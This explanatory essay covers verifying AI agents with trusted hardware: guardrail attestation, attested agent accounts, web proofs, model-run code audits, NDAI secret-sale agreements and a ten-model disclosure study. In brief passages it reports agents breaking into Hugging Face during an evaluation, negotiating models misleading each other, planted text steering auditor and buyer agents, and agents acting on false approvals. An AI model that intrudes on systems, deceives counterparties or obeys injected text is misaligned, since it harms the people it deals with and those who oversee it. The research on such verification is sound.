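Many developers treat their agents' prompts as trade secrets, so *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing only the guardrail. A public "wrapper" program contains the guardrail and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent, including its tool calls. The chip measures the wrapper but not the private agent, which the wrapper then loads.

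When a user sends a message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and hashes the message together with the reply. The TEE signs a report containing this hash and the wrapper's measurement. The user recomputes the hash from the text they see, so the check fails if the developer has altered a word. The system can also hash the reply alone, but a developer could then present a genuine reply as the answer to a different message.

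The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These rely on Amazon's software to isolate and measure the program, so the user has to trust Amazon. The team changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the reply 100 times, and verification correctly failed every time. These tests check the implementation but don't show whether it would resist a skilled attacker.

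In the enclave, replies took 25% to 38% longer to generate than on an ordinary server, and the guardrail took 28% to 30% longer. Signing added about 0.1 seconds, and checking took 0.005 seconds. The enclave needs a larger server, which costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8. That is a small expense for a business but a considerable one for a hobbyist running a chatbot.

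The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but a guardrail can be wrong. In the team's tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also study it for ways past it. A flaw in the wrapper might let the private agent bypass the guardrail, so the team suggests limiting the private part to text such as prompts, which cannot run as a program. The team also warns developers against advertising the system as proof of safety.

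Another gap in the prototype is that Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the report proves that the wrapper called the service, but not which model the service used. A proof of inference such as FlashProve's could in principle fill this gap. Proof-of-Guardrail is therefore most useful against a developer who would skip a guardrail through carelessness or to save money, and much less useful against one who is actively trying to deceive users.

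### An agent with its own account

Attested code doesn't stop a developer who knows an agent's password from posting in its name. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. In 2024 the AI company Nous Research and members of Teleport and Flashbots, a blockchain research group, tried to prevent this for one account on X. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the launch to 29 October.

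Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how developers handed over an email account and an X account to a program inside a TEE. The developers gave the program both passwords, and it used a web browser to change them to new ones it had generated. It linked the X account to that email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out every other session. The email account had no recovery option, so the developers could not regain access by resetting the password. The program requested an attestation that included the X account's name only after completing these steps, so a valid attestation for that name showed that the handover was complete. The agent then posted every 30 minutes.

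The developers could still switch off the machine. The program was also set to reveal the passwords to them after seven days to let them recover the account, so the proof of exclusive control covered only that week. The agent sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models, and observers had to trust OpenRouter to run the stated model.

### VET and web proofs

Like that one, most agents use models and tools that other companies run, and only some light software runs on the operator's machine. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), developed at the University of Oxford, is designed for such agents. It assumes that the outside services are honest but that the host, whoever runs the agent's own software, may replace models, alter inputs or invent outputs.

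VET starts with an Agent Identity Document. For the model and each tool, it gives a web address, hashes of the code that writes requests and reads replies, and the kind of proof to expect. A hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so an operator that switches to another model has to give the agent a new identity.

The main kind of proof is a web proof. Websites protect their traffic with TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. In a TLS session, the client and the server share the keys that encrypt and authenticate their messages. The client could therefore forge a reply from the server, so a saved session doesn't prove to anyone else what the server sent. A web proof adds a third party, called a notary.

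1. The host connects to the server, but the host and the notary carry out the client's side of the session jointly, using MPC. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The host sends its request and receives the reply. The server sees an ordinary connection and needs no new software. Only the host can read the messages.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without learning its contents.
4. The host shows the verifier selected parts of the exchange and hides others, such as the password for the service.
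5. The verifier checks those parts against the commitment, the notary's signature and the server's public key.

The verifier then knows that the server sent this reply to this request. It still has to trust the server about which model wrote the reply, and trust the notary not to help the host forge an exchange. If the operator keeps its prompt secret, the verifier also cannot check whether the operator used the prompt to dictate the answer.

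A lower-overhead alternative is a TEE proxy, a program in a TEE that forwards each request and signs a record of the exchange. The proxy handles messages unencrypted, so anyone who could read the TEE's memory would see the operator's passwords and prompts. VET therefore recommends proxies for public data and web proofs when the exchange contains secrets.

Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, a trading agent that gets prices and market sentiment through a TEE proxy and trading decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 through web proofs. In VET, the verifier checks each proof and whether the steps are consistent with each other. For example, the price in the model's prompt must match the one the price service returned. An attacker who breaks one of the proof systems could falsify the part of the record that system covers.

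The team measured the time per message with short requests and replies.

| Model | Direct | TEE proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

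The slowdown was less than threefold for first messages, which the paper gives as the typical figure, but by the 32nd message it was more than threefold for four of the five models. Each request repeats the whole conversation so far, and a web proof takes longer when there is more text. Summarising older messages would reduce the slowdown. The public notary in the test also accepted only 4 KB of outgoing data per session, less than many agents' standing instructions. The team's own notaries accepted 64 KB.

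VeriTrade took 5.8 seconds per decision with web proofs and 4.2 seconds with a proxy. These delays matter little to an agent that trades occasionally. A more serious problem is that a malicious host can run the agent several times and act only on the decision it prefers, which will still have a valid proof. The host can also present an old decision as new. Timestamps would reveal that a decision is old, but they would not reveal other runs that the host discarded within the same minute.

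### When the code is secret

If the supplier keeps its agent's code private, attestation can show the manufacturer that the program hasn't changed since yesterday, but not what the program does. The hash the manufacturer receives could belong to a careful agent or to one with a backdoor.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles to solving this with zero-knowledge proofs. A proof about code doesn't show that a live agent is running it, and a property such as "contains no backdoor" is hard to turn into equations. The first obstacle seems manageable, because the proof could refer to the same hash as the attestation. The second motivates a different proposal, in which a language model inside a TEE reads the code and the TEE signs the model's verdict.

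Breckenridge and colleagues give the example of a merchant who wants to know whether a bill-payment service deletes customers' card numbers. The service won't reveal its code, but it can let the model inspect the code and give the merchant the verdict and the code's hash.

But the model reads source code, while the chip measures the finished program. Imamura connects the two with a second TEE that builds the program from the source. The merchant can then compare three signed statements, shown here with made-up, shortened hashes.

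| Signed by | Statement |
|---|---|
| The TEE that builds the program | Source code 3f produces program 9c |
| The TEE that audits the code | Source code 3f passed the card-number audit |
| The TEE that runs the service | Program 9c is running |

The merchant never sees the source code or the program, but it needs to inspect the software that builds and audits the program. That software must be public, or the merchant would only be trusting another unexplained hash. The merchant should also specify the audit, because a developer could otherwise run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Libraries that the program loads while running need separate checks. Imamura's prototype ran a conventional security scanner on Python code, so it shows how to sign an audit but not how well a model would perform one.

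*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested a model as the auditor. The buyer's side asks questions, and the auditor may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so that nobody can use it to copy the code. Each answer conveys at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits. That is too little to extract a 256-bit key, but four such sessions would be enough, so the owner must also limit the number of sessions.

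Rowstron, who works at ARIA, tested the auditing system on the public code of 21 computer-science papers. When given the right paper, it found that the code fully implemented the paper in 18 cases. When given a randomly chosen wrong paper, it correctly answered "no" in all 21. Audits of five broad questions took between 20 and 85 minutes.

The results were less reliable on three questions about the code alone, the kind a counterparty would care about most. Swapping the paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 changed, including the answers for 8 of the 21 projects on whether the code implemented all its cryptography correctly. The system also rated one project's code as complete, although a comparison tool with full access found that the source files were empty skeletons.

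The test also emulated the TEE and sent code to a remote model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so it did not demonstrate full privacy. A dishonest owner could plant text in the code to mislead the auditor. Rowstron responds that the signed record would preserve evidence of the attempt. But only the owner can decrypt the detailed record, so a cheated buyer might need a court order to see it. Allen and colleagues say it is an open question how to make such audits withstand code written specifically to pass them.

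### A common format for the evidence

Each of these systems produces its own kind of record, so an agent that deals with many strangers would need software to check every kind. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open standard for such records. The security company OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), then contributed it to the foundation.

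A TRACE record ties together the hardware and software that ran, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, compares it to a tamper-resistant receipt. TRACE combines existing internet standards for formatting the claims, defining the roles of those who make and check them, and publishing them in a log. TII (2026) is contributing expertise in post-quantum cryptography, which matters because firms may have to keep these records for many years.

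The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software in its first ten weeks. Download counts include automated installations, so they are a poor measure of how many firms rely on it. Neutral governance prevents a single vendor from controlling the format, but if the software that enforces a policy is private, a verifier who receives its hash still cannot tell what the code does.

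OPAQUE promoted the standard by citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It argued that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. A TRACE record could help investigators work that out afterwards, but stopping a break-in requires a control that acts before the record is complete.

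## Selling a secret without first giving it away: NDAI agreements

Attestation can assure the manufacturer that only an approved program will read its drawings. Selling an idea is harder, because the buyer has to examine it before paying. Suppose the supplier has found a way to harden steel gears at half the usual cost and wants the manufacturer to invest in it. The manufacturer won't pay without seeing the process, but once its engineers have seen it, they can use it without paying.

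The economist Kenneth Arrow described this disclosure paradox in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer cannot know what information is worth until he has it, Arrow wrote, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". A cautious buyer may offer the average value of ideas of that kind. Owners of better ideas then stay away, which lowers the average and the next offer.

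Arrow thought the law could solve only part of the problem. It is hard to separate one piece of information from similar ones, using an idea tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know to other firms. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) helps only if the inventor can detect a breach, prove it and afford to sue.

Researchers proposed technical solutions before AI agents could carry them out well. *Raziel* (2018), a design for private blockchain contracts, proposed using secure computation to value information without disclosing it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) simulated a market in which agents buy passages from research papers. Each buyer's agent reads a passage before deciding whether to buy it, and the market erases declined passages from the agent's memory. Buyers got better answers when their agents could inspect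 passages before buying. The researchers ran the market themselves, so nobody had to prove that the erasure had happened.

### What the seller loses by talking

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, February 2025) proposed putting both agents in a TEE and worked out the economics. The name combines NDA and AI. Some of the authors work for businesses with an interest in the idea: Pantera Capital, which invests in blockchain companies, and Teleport and Flashbots, which develop such systems.

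In the paper's model, an invention is worth ω (omega) if the buyer invests. Without the buyer, the seller can still earn a fraction of that value, α₀ω. Only the seller knows ω, and the buyer won't invest without seeing some of the invention. The seller decides how much to disclose, and the buyer then either pays or uses what it has seen without paying.

Suppose the hardening process is worth £1 million with the manufacturer's investment (ω = 1) and 40% of that without it (α₀ = 0.4). If the supplier discloses half of the process, the manufacturer can take £500,000 worth of it without paying. The supplier is left with 40% of the other half, or £200,000, compared with £400,000 if it had disclosed nothing. Disclosing any other amount also costs the supplier money, so it discloses nothing and the manufacturer doesn't invest.

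This calculation leaves out courts, patents and reputation, so it overstates the difficulty for firms that deal with each other every year. It is more accurate for two agents that have never met and may never meet again.

### The five steps

1. The supplier learns what its invention is worth. The manufacturer knows only the range of possible values.
2. Each side decides whether to send an agent into the TEE. If either declines, they are back in the situation without protection.
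3. The manufacturer gives its agent a budget, and the supplier gives its agent the invention.
4. Inside the TEE, the supplier's agent shows the invention to the manufacturer's agent, and they bargain. The manufacturer's agent offers a price or leaves. The supplier's agent checks the offer and accepts it or leaves.
5. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the manufacturer and the payment to the supplier. If either leaves, or time runs out, the TEE deletes the session.

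Both sides can use attestation to check in advance that the program follows these steps. The program must also control the money before bargaining begins, so that the payment is binding.

Stephenson and colleagues predict the price using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula in economics that selects the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains, compared with having no deal. Here a deal creates £1 million, and without one the supplier has £400,000, so the two sides have £600,000 to divide. The product is largest when they divide it equally (in millions of pounds, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, whereas 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). Each side therefore gains £300,000, and the manufacturer pays £400,000 + £300,000 = £700,000. Without the TEE, the supplier would have £400,000 and the manufacturer nothing.

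In general, the seller receives its fallback plus half of what remains, so the price is ω(1 + α₀)/2. The seller's share is θ (theta) = (1 + α₀)/2, which equals 0.7 here.

The supplier therefore benefits from exaggerating its fallback. If it convinces the manufacturer's agent that α₀ is 0.8, the price rises to £900,000. The TEE cannot check this claim, because the supplier's other opportunities lie outside it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that language models mislead each other about their limits. In its experiments, agents haggled over goods such as rice and soap. When only one agent knew both sides' limits, a judge model rated its honesty at between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The other agent was mildly credulous. Even so, the better-informed agents got less than half of the gains, because they opened with softer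 offers and conceded more. Training a small model to maximise its profit made it a stronger but less honest bargainer.

The manufacturer can use its budget in a similar way. If it gives its agent only £500,000, the supplier's agent has to choose between that sum and a fallback of £400,000. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the supplier's agent could hold back part of the invention, or that both sides could inspect the budget first.

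An agent may also reveal its own limit. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, uses a scripted opponent that offers exactly the agent's limit as soon as the agent reveals it. A TEE does not prevent this, because it hides the conversation from outsiders but not from the other agent.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Someone who breaks into the TEE can steal the invention. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among TEEs run by several providers, so that any k providers can reconstruct it together but a smaller group learns nothing. They then ask how valuable a secret must be before k providers would profit from stealing it.

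Suppose that each provider's breach has a probability p of coming to light, independently of the others. All k providers escape detection with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and each then gains an equal part of the secret's value, ω/k. Otherwise at least one breach comes to light and each provider pays a penalty C. Stealing doesn't pay if

(1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] × C.

Multiplying both sides by k and dividing by (1 − p)ᵏ gives the largest secret that is safe, called Φ (phi):

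Φ = kC[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ.

The corresponding inequality in the paper contains a misprint. It gives the probability of detection as pᵏ, which is the probability of catching all k breaches. The formula for Φ that follows is correct.

With three providers and a 10% chance of detecting each breach, (1 − p)³ is 0.729, so Φ is 3C × 0.271/0.729, or about 1.1C. If the chance of detection is 50%, Φ is 21C.

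| Chance of detecting each breach | One provider | Three providers | Five providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005C | 0.045C | 0.13C |
| 10% | 0.11C | 1.1C | 3.5C |
| 50% | 1C | 21C | 155C |

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. Stephenson and colleagues, who call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", set p at 0.5% and suppose that three of five cloud providers must collude to steal the secret. They assume that a conspiracy is easier to notice than separate breaches, which raises the chance of catching the three from 1.5% to 4.4%. They set the penalty at $7.5 billion, assuming that a detected breach would wipe out a provider's future profits from TEE services. The largest safe secret is then worth about $1 billion, or about $340 million if a conspiracy is no easier to notice than separate breaches.

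Even the lower figure would cover most trade secrets, but it applies to one theft of one secret, and a single breach could expose many negotiations. The penalty also does little to deter an outside thief, who has no cloud business to lose. Researchers have already broken TEEs using physical access and modest equipment.

The invention is also at risk during bargaining, because the manufacturer's agent has to read it. If the agent does so inside a single TEE, a thief needs to break only that TEE, and the first column of the table applies. Running the agents under multiparty computation would avoid this, but multiparty computation is very slow for a large language model.

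If an invention is worth more than Φ, the seller discloses only the part that the hardware can protect. Suppose Φ is £600,000 in the example. The supplier sells £600,000 worth of the process for £420,000 and keeps the rest, which is worth £160,000 to it, for a total of £580,000. That is still better than £400,000. But this calculation assumes that the supplier can divide the process into parts that are useful separately, and part of a process may be worth nothing on its own.

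### When the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues next drop the assumption that the agents make no errors, and let the manufacturer's agent price the invention too high or too low by a random amount. To limit the damage, the supplier's agent rejects any offer below the supplier's proper share, and the budget stops the manufacturer's agent from paying more than the correct price of the most valuable invention. If the supplier's share is 70% and inventions are worth up to £1 million, the budget is £700,000.

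Under the paper's assumptions, the manufacturer then comes out ahead on average if its agent's errors stay within about £360,000 in either direction, compared with £300,000 without a budget cap. When the seller's share is 60%, the cap raises the limit more, from £400,000 to £600,000. These limits are large, given that the average invention is worth £500,000.

The paper's detailed calculation uses much larger errors, of up to twice the seller's share, θ. The buyer's average gain is then (6 − 11θ)/24, which is positive only if θ is below 6/11, or about 55%. That requires a seller whose fallback is worth less than a tenth of the invention. In the example, θ is 0.7, so the manufacturer would lose about £71,000 per negotiation on average and would do better to stay out of the TEE. The paper's conclusion that the arrangement withstands "surprisingly high error levels" therefore holds best for sellers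 with poor alternatives.

Even small errors lose money, because half of them are underpayments and the supplier's agent rejects every underpayment. It would turn down £690,000, for example, and be left with £400,000. If it instead accepted anything above £400,000, a manufacturer's agent that knew this would offer £401,000. Alternatively, the manufacturer's agent could add a small premium to every offer. This is worthwhile when errors are small, because a little extra money saves many deals. With the very large errors in the paper's calculation, the premium costs more than it recovers.

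Rules like these can prevent a bad trade without producing a good one. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which two Claude Sonnet 5 agents bargained over an item that cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. The seller asked for 70 and the buyer offered 32. A safeguard blocked the trade and both got nothing, although any price between 35 and 41.4 would have benefited both.

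The supplier's agent can make mistakes too. The paper treats these as disclosing too little, which lowers the price but doesn't expose the secret. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested how much language models disclose inside a TEE.

### Forgetting as a move in a game

The arrangement depends on deleting the session. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, October 2025) studies deletion as a strategy in its own right. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done. The paper adds an imaginary pill that makes a player forget chosen facts, and the other players can see the player take it. Formally, the pill merges situations that the player could previously tell apart. For example, if a player knows whether an opponent chose A or B and then takes the pill, the player has to act without knowing which.

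With the pill, a buyer can pay a deposit, inspect a secret, and then either keep the secret and give up the deposit or forget the secret and get the deposit back. The seller can also take the pill, which protects the buyer because a seller who has forgotten the secret cannot sell it to a competitor. An AI agent that made a discovery inside a TEE could forget it this way, but a human inventor cannot. The manufacturer would therefore still need an ordinary contract to keep the supplier from selling the hardening process again.

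Forgetting can also make a player a stronger bargainer. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer who would pay up to $12,000 for a rug that the vendor values at $2,000. The vendor asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Each suspects that the other may be too stubborn ever to give in, so each pretends to be stubborn and waits. Whoever gives in gains $2,000, and the other gains $8,000. In equilibrium, each gives in at a random time, and the average delay is long enough that neither expects to gain more by waiting than by giving in immediately. Each side therefore gets the equivalent of $2,000 on average, and the delay wastes the remaining $6,000 of the $10,000 they could have gained together.

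Now the buyer takes a pill that makes it forget how long it has been waiting. Every moment looks like the first, so waiting never convinces the buyer that the vendor is stubborn or gives it a reason to concede. The vendor sees this and sells for $4,000. The vendor still gains $2,000, while the buyer gains $8,000. Forgetting eliminates the cost of the delay, but the side that forgets keeps all of the saving. Schlegel and Sun solve only the case in which one side can forget, and if both could, each might wait forever for the other.

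A promise to forget is useful only if others can rely on it, and asking an agent to forget is not enough. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six widely used memory systems for agents on 135 deletion requests. No system fully carried out more than 1.5% of them, and most carried out none. Some left information that simple questions could still retrieve, and others deleted far more than the user had asked. One reason information survives is that a memory system may store the same fact in a transcript, a summary and a note.

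A TEE avoids this problem by destroying the agent's entire working memory, provided the approved program never sent any of it elsewhere. The TEE must also stop the operator from restarting the session from a saved copy. Cryptographers call a program that can run only once a one-time program, and Schlegel and Sun note that practical versions rely on TEEs.

Firms can already hire an independent expert to examine an invention under an NDA, and much of what NDAI zones offer is a cheaper form of that service. Unlike an expert, however, a zone can verifiably delete the information afterwards. This also protects the buyer. If the deal falls through and the manufacturer later develops a similar process, it can show that its staff never saw the supplier's process.

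### What a refusal gives away

In the model, every negotiation between perfect agents ends in a deal, so there are no refusals to interpret. Real negotiations often fail, and a failed one can leak information because the manufacturer knows what it told its agent to look for. For example, it might tell the agent to leave after one minute if the process uses a polymer coating and after two minutes if it doesn't. The TEE would still delete the session, but the manufacturer could tell from its length whether the process uses the coating.

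Stephenson and colleagues object to using zero-knowledge proofs to show that an invention has some property, because even a single fact can be valuable. During the Second World War, they argue, the mere news of a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. The same objection applies to refusals in their own scheme, since a refusal can also reveal a valuable fact.

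An agent that can leave in any of 60 minutes can convey almost six bits per session by choosing when to leave. The number of sessions therefore needs a limit, as it does in audits of secret code, but the manufacturer could return under another name. A fee for each session would make probing expensive but would also discourage honest buyers.

It is better to announce every failure at the same fixed time, without revealing which agent left. The manufacturer then learns only whether there was a deal, and it has to pay if there was. The outcome can still reveal something about the process's value. For example, if the manufacturer has openly set a budget of £500,000 and the supplier's agent insists on its 70% share, a refusal suggests that the process is worth more than about £710,000.

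### Judging an invention from inside

In the model, the manufacturer's agent knows what the invention is worth as soon as it sees it. This is nearly true for some secrets, because the agent can run a faster program on test data or check a mathematical proof inside the TEE. But it cannot test a new way of hardening gears there, because that requires a physical gear.

Without an experiment, the agent has to rely on judgement. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas had performed better on a benchmark. GPT-5, released in 2025, was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much smaller model trained for the task reached 77.1%. Later models may do better, but this was a fairly easy version of the problem because it required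 a ranking, not a price. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), no model correctly gave an idea the lowest rating for novelty. A buyer's agent with that bias would pay for ideas that were already public.

The supplier could include test results, but they might be invented. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that certified instruments should sign their raw measurements, along with the time and the machine's settings. A signed hardness reading would be good evidence of what the instrument measured, but it wouldn't show that the gear being tested came from the new process.

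True evidence can also mislead. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to the gears. Suppose the manufacturer's agent thinks the process has a 10% chance of working in a full-sized factory, and a successful trial raises its estimate to 40%. The supplier also knows of a problem in that trial that would lower the estimate to 20%. If the price rises with the estimate, the supplier earns most by showing the trial and leaving out the problem. The paper proposes letting the buyer's agent buy more information about what it is inspecting, for instance from a fact-checker, before it decides. In an NDAI zone, the fact-checker would also have to work inside the TEE.

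Full inspection still has an advantage over zero-knowledge proofs, because an agent that sees the whole invention has a better idea of what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel. The machine turns out to be an elephant, and the buyer didn't think to ask how much water it drinks.

Inspection also exposes the buyer's agent to manipulation. Like the owner of audited code, the supplier could plant misleading text, here to make the agent overvalue the process. Stephenson and colleagues assume that pricing errors average out to zero, and suggest correcting a known bias by telling the agent to offer less, but an attacker can adapt to that correction. If the text made the agent spend its full £700,000 every time, the manufacturer would lose an average of £200,000 per invention in the model.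 It would soon lose more, because people with worthless inventions would have the most to gain from the trick.

The budget caps the loss on each deal, and a separate program could check the price against fixed rules. But deletion helps the attacker, because a failed attempt leaves no transcript for the manufacturer to study, and the attacker can try again with different wording. Keeping an encrypted record, as in audits of secret code, would preserve the evidence, but a copy of the secret could then survive the failed deal.

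## Do agents trust a secure environment? A test on ten language models

In the economic model of Stephenson and colleagues, a seller whose secret the hardware can protect should let its agent disclose all of it inside an NDAI zone. Enrico Bottazzi and Pia Park looked for this openness in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. They first prototyped an app that judged whether two people were compatible and kept their profiles private unless they matched. The profiles varied too much to score consistently, so the researchers turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then submit their moves in secret. A player's plans take the place of the seller's secret. Players in a zone can discuss their plans without risking a leak if they fail to agree, so the researchers expected more and stronger alliances.

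Language models that negotiated in zones formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly than models that negotiated in the ordinary way. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models did not recognise the zone as safe. The zone's rules could also be responsible. A zone erases failed talks, which a player may need to remember to judge whom to trust later, so alliances could suffer even among players who fully trust the hardware.

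The researchers therefore set the game aside and directly tested how the models responded to evidence of security. They published the results in March 2026, and ARIA funded the work.

### Four versions of one negotiation

In each run, a language model played the seller's agent. It received one message, in which the buyer's agent asked for the full technical details of an invention, and it wrote one reply. Its prompt summarised the theory of NDAI agreements, including the warning that real TEEs are imperfect, and told it to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. The rest of the prompt came in four versions:

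- No TEE: the agent was not in a TEE, and its messages might leak.
- Claim only: the agent was in a TEE, which would erase the negotiation if it failed.
- Claim and pass: the prompt made the same claim and required the agent to call an attestation tool before replying. The tool returned a valid attestation.
- Claim and fail: the prompt was identical, but the tool returned a failed attestation.

The researchers ran every combination of ten models, ten inventions and four versions five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared each reply with a list of the invention's components and scored each component from 0 to 1. A component scored 0.3 if the seller named the approach without specifics, 0.5 if it gave about half of the key details, and 1 if it gave everything. The disclosure score is the average of the component scores.

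| Seller's model | No TEE | Claim only | Claim and pass | Claim and fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
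| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| All models | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

The bare claim of a TEE raised average disclosure by 0.142, although nothing supported it. A passing attestation added only 0.023. A failing one cut disclosure by 0.354 compared with the claim alone, and every model then disclosed less than it had when the prompt said there was no TEE. (The paper labels the 0.354 as the gap between a pass and a fail, but that gap is 0.377.)

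The average effect of a pass is small because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed 0.403 more after a pass, while GPT-4o disclosed 0.531 less and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.406 less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing in at least half of their runs after a pass. A pass raised average disclosure across the other eight models from 0.39 to 0.54. Of those eight, only Kimi K2.5 disclosed less, and its drop of 0.088 is small enough to be chance.

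Bottazzi and Park also calculate how much weight each model gives to the attestation compared with the claim:

index = (change due to the pass) / (size of the change due to the claim + size of the change due to the pass).

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the claim raised disclosure by 0.053 and the pass raised it by another 0.403, so the index is 0.403/0.456, or 0.88. GPT-4o scores −0.81 because the pass reduced its disclosure. GPT-5.2 scores 0.09 because it already disclosed nearly everything after the claim alone. The index doesn't measure how well an agent would do in a zone. Grok 3 has the highest value, 0.97, but it disclosed only 0.281 after a pass.

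In theory, a seller's agent should score 0 without a TEE and 1 with a secure one. GPT-5.2 came closest to 1 after a passed attestation, but it disclosed more than half of the invention when told in its prompt that messages might leak. Even after a failed attestation, it disclosed more than Claude Opus 4.6 did in any version. Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished best between the two attestation results, scoring 0.791 after a pass and 0.067 after a fail.

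### What a disclosure score measures

The experiment used no real TEE. The passing "attestation" was a short list of fields stating, for example, that the chip's signature was valid and that the measurement matched. Bottazzi and Park left out a real TEE to save money and time, and because outsiders cannot read the replies inside a real zone to score them. A later test could solve the scoring problem by running the judge inside the zone and releasing only the score. The lack of a real TEE matters little for their question, since a model in a real zone would also see the result of the check as text.

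A more serious problem is that the versions with an attestation give the agent both a result and an instruction to check the environment, while the claim-only version gives neither. The instruction alone might make an agent more suspicious, which could account for some of GPT-4o's drop. A control in which the tool returned something irrelevant would help separate the two effects.

The passing and failing versions differ only in what the tool returned, so they make the cleanest comparison. All ten models disclosed more after a pass than after a fail, which weakens the paper's conclusion that models "can reliably detect danger signals but cannot reliably verify safety". The models respond to a pass, but some respond far too weakly for a zone to be useful.

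Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of trust. An agent may be sure that the zone is secure and still begin with an outline, particularly when the buyer hasn't mentioned a price. The agents had another reason to hold back, because they were told in the prompt that the most valuable inventions call for partial disclosure, but not what this one was worth. Asking each agent to estimate the chance of a leak would have helped distinguish distrust of the hardware from caution in bargaining.

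All ten models now have successors, and the two that reacted most strangely to a passing attestation were already old in March 2026. Later work suggests that the inconsistency has not disappeared. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a statement that might be false, such as that someone had approved a $100 expense claim, and recorded whether they asked to make the payment. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super asked to act on false statements half of the time when they were unsigned, and never when the prompt described the source's identity as verified. But that description also made it 57 percentage points less likely to act on true statements, much as GPT-4o withdrew after a passing attestation. The description made no difference to Claude Sonnet 5, which never acted on the false statements, or to Llama 4 Maverick, which nearly always did.

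### Whether the agent should be the judge

An agent's only information about its surroundings is the text it receives, and the operator controls that text. An operator that lies about having a TEE can also fake the tool that checks for one.

Suppose one operator in five is dishonest and always fakes a pass. In 100 sessions, the agent sees 100 passes, of which 20 are fake, so the chance that it is being deceived is 20% both before and after the check. If only half of the dishonest operators could fake a pass, the agent would see 90 passes, 10 of them fake, and a pass would lower the risk to 11%. A failure is much more informative, because an operator that wants the secret has no reason to fake one. It is therefore partly reasonable for a model to react strongly to a failure and weakly to a pass, but GPT-5.2 was wrong to believe the claim in the first place.

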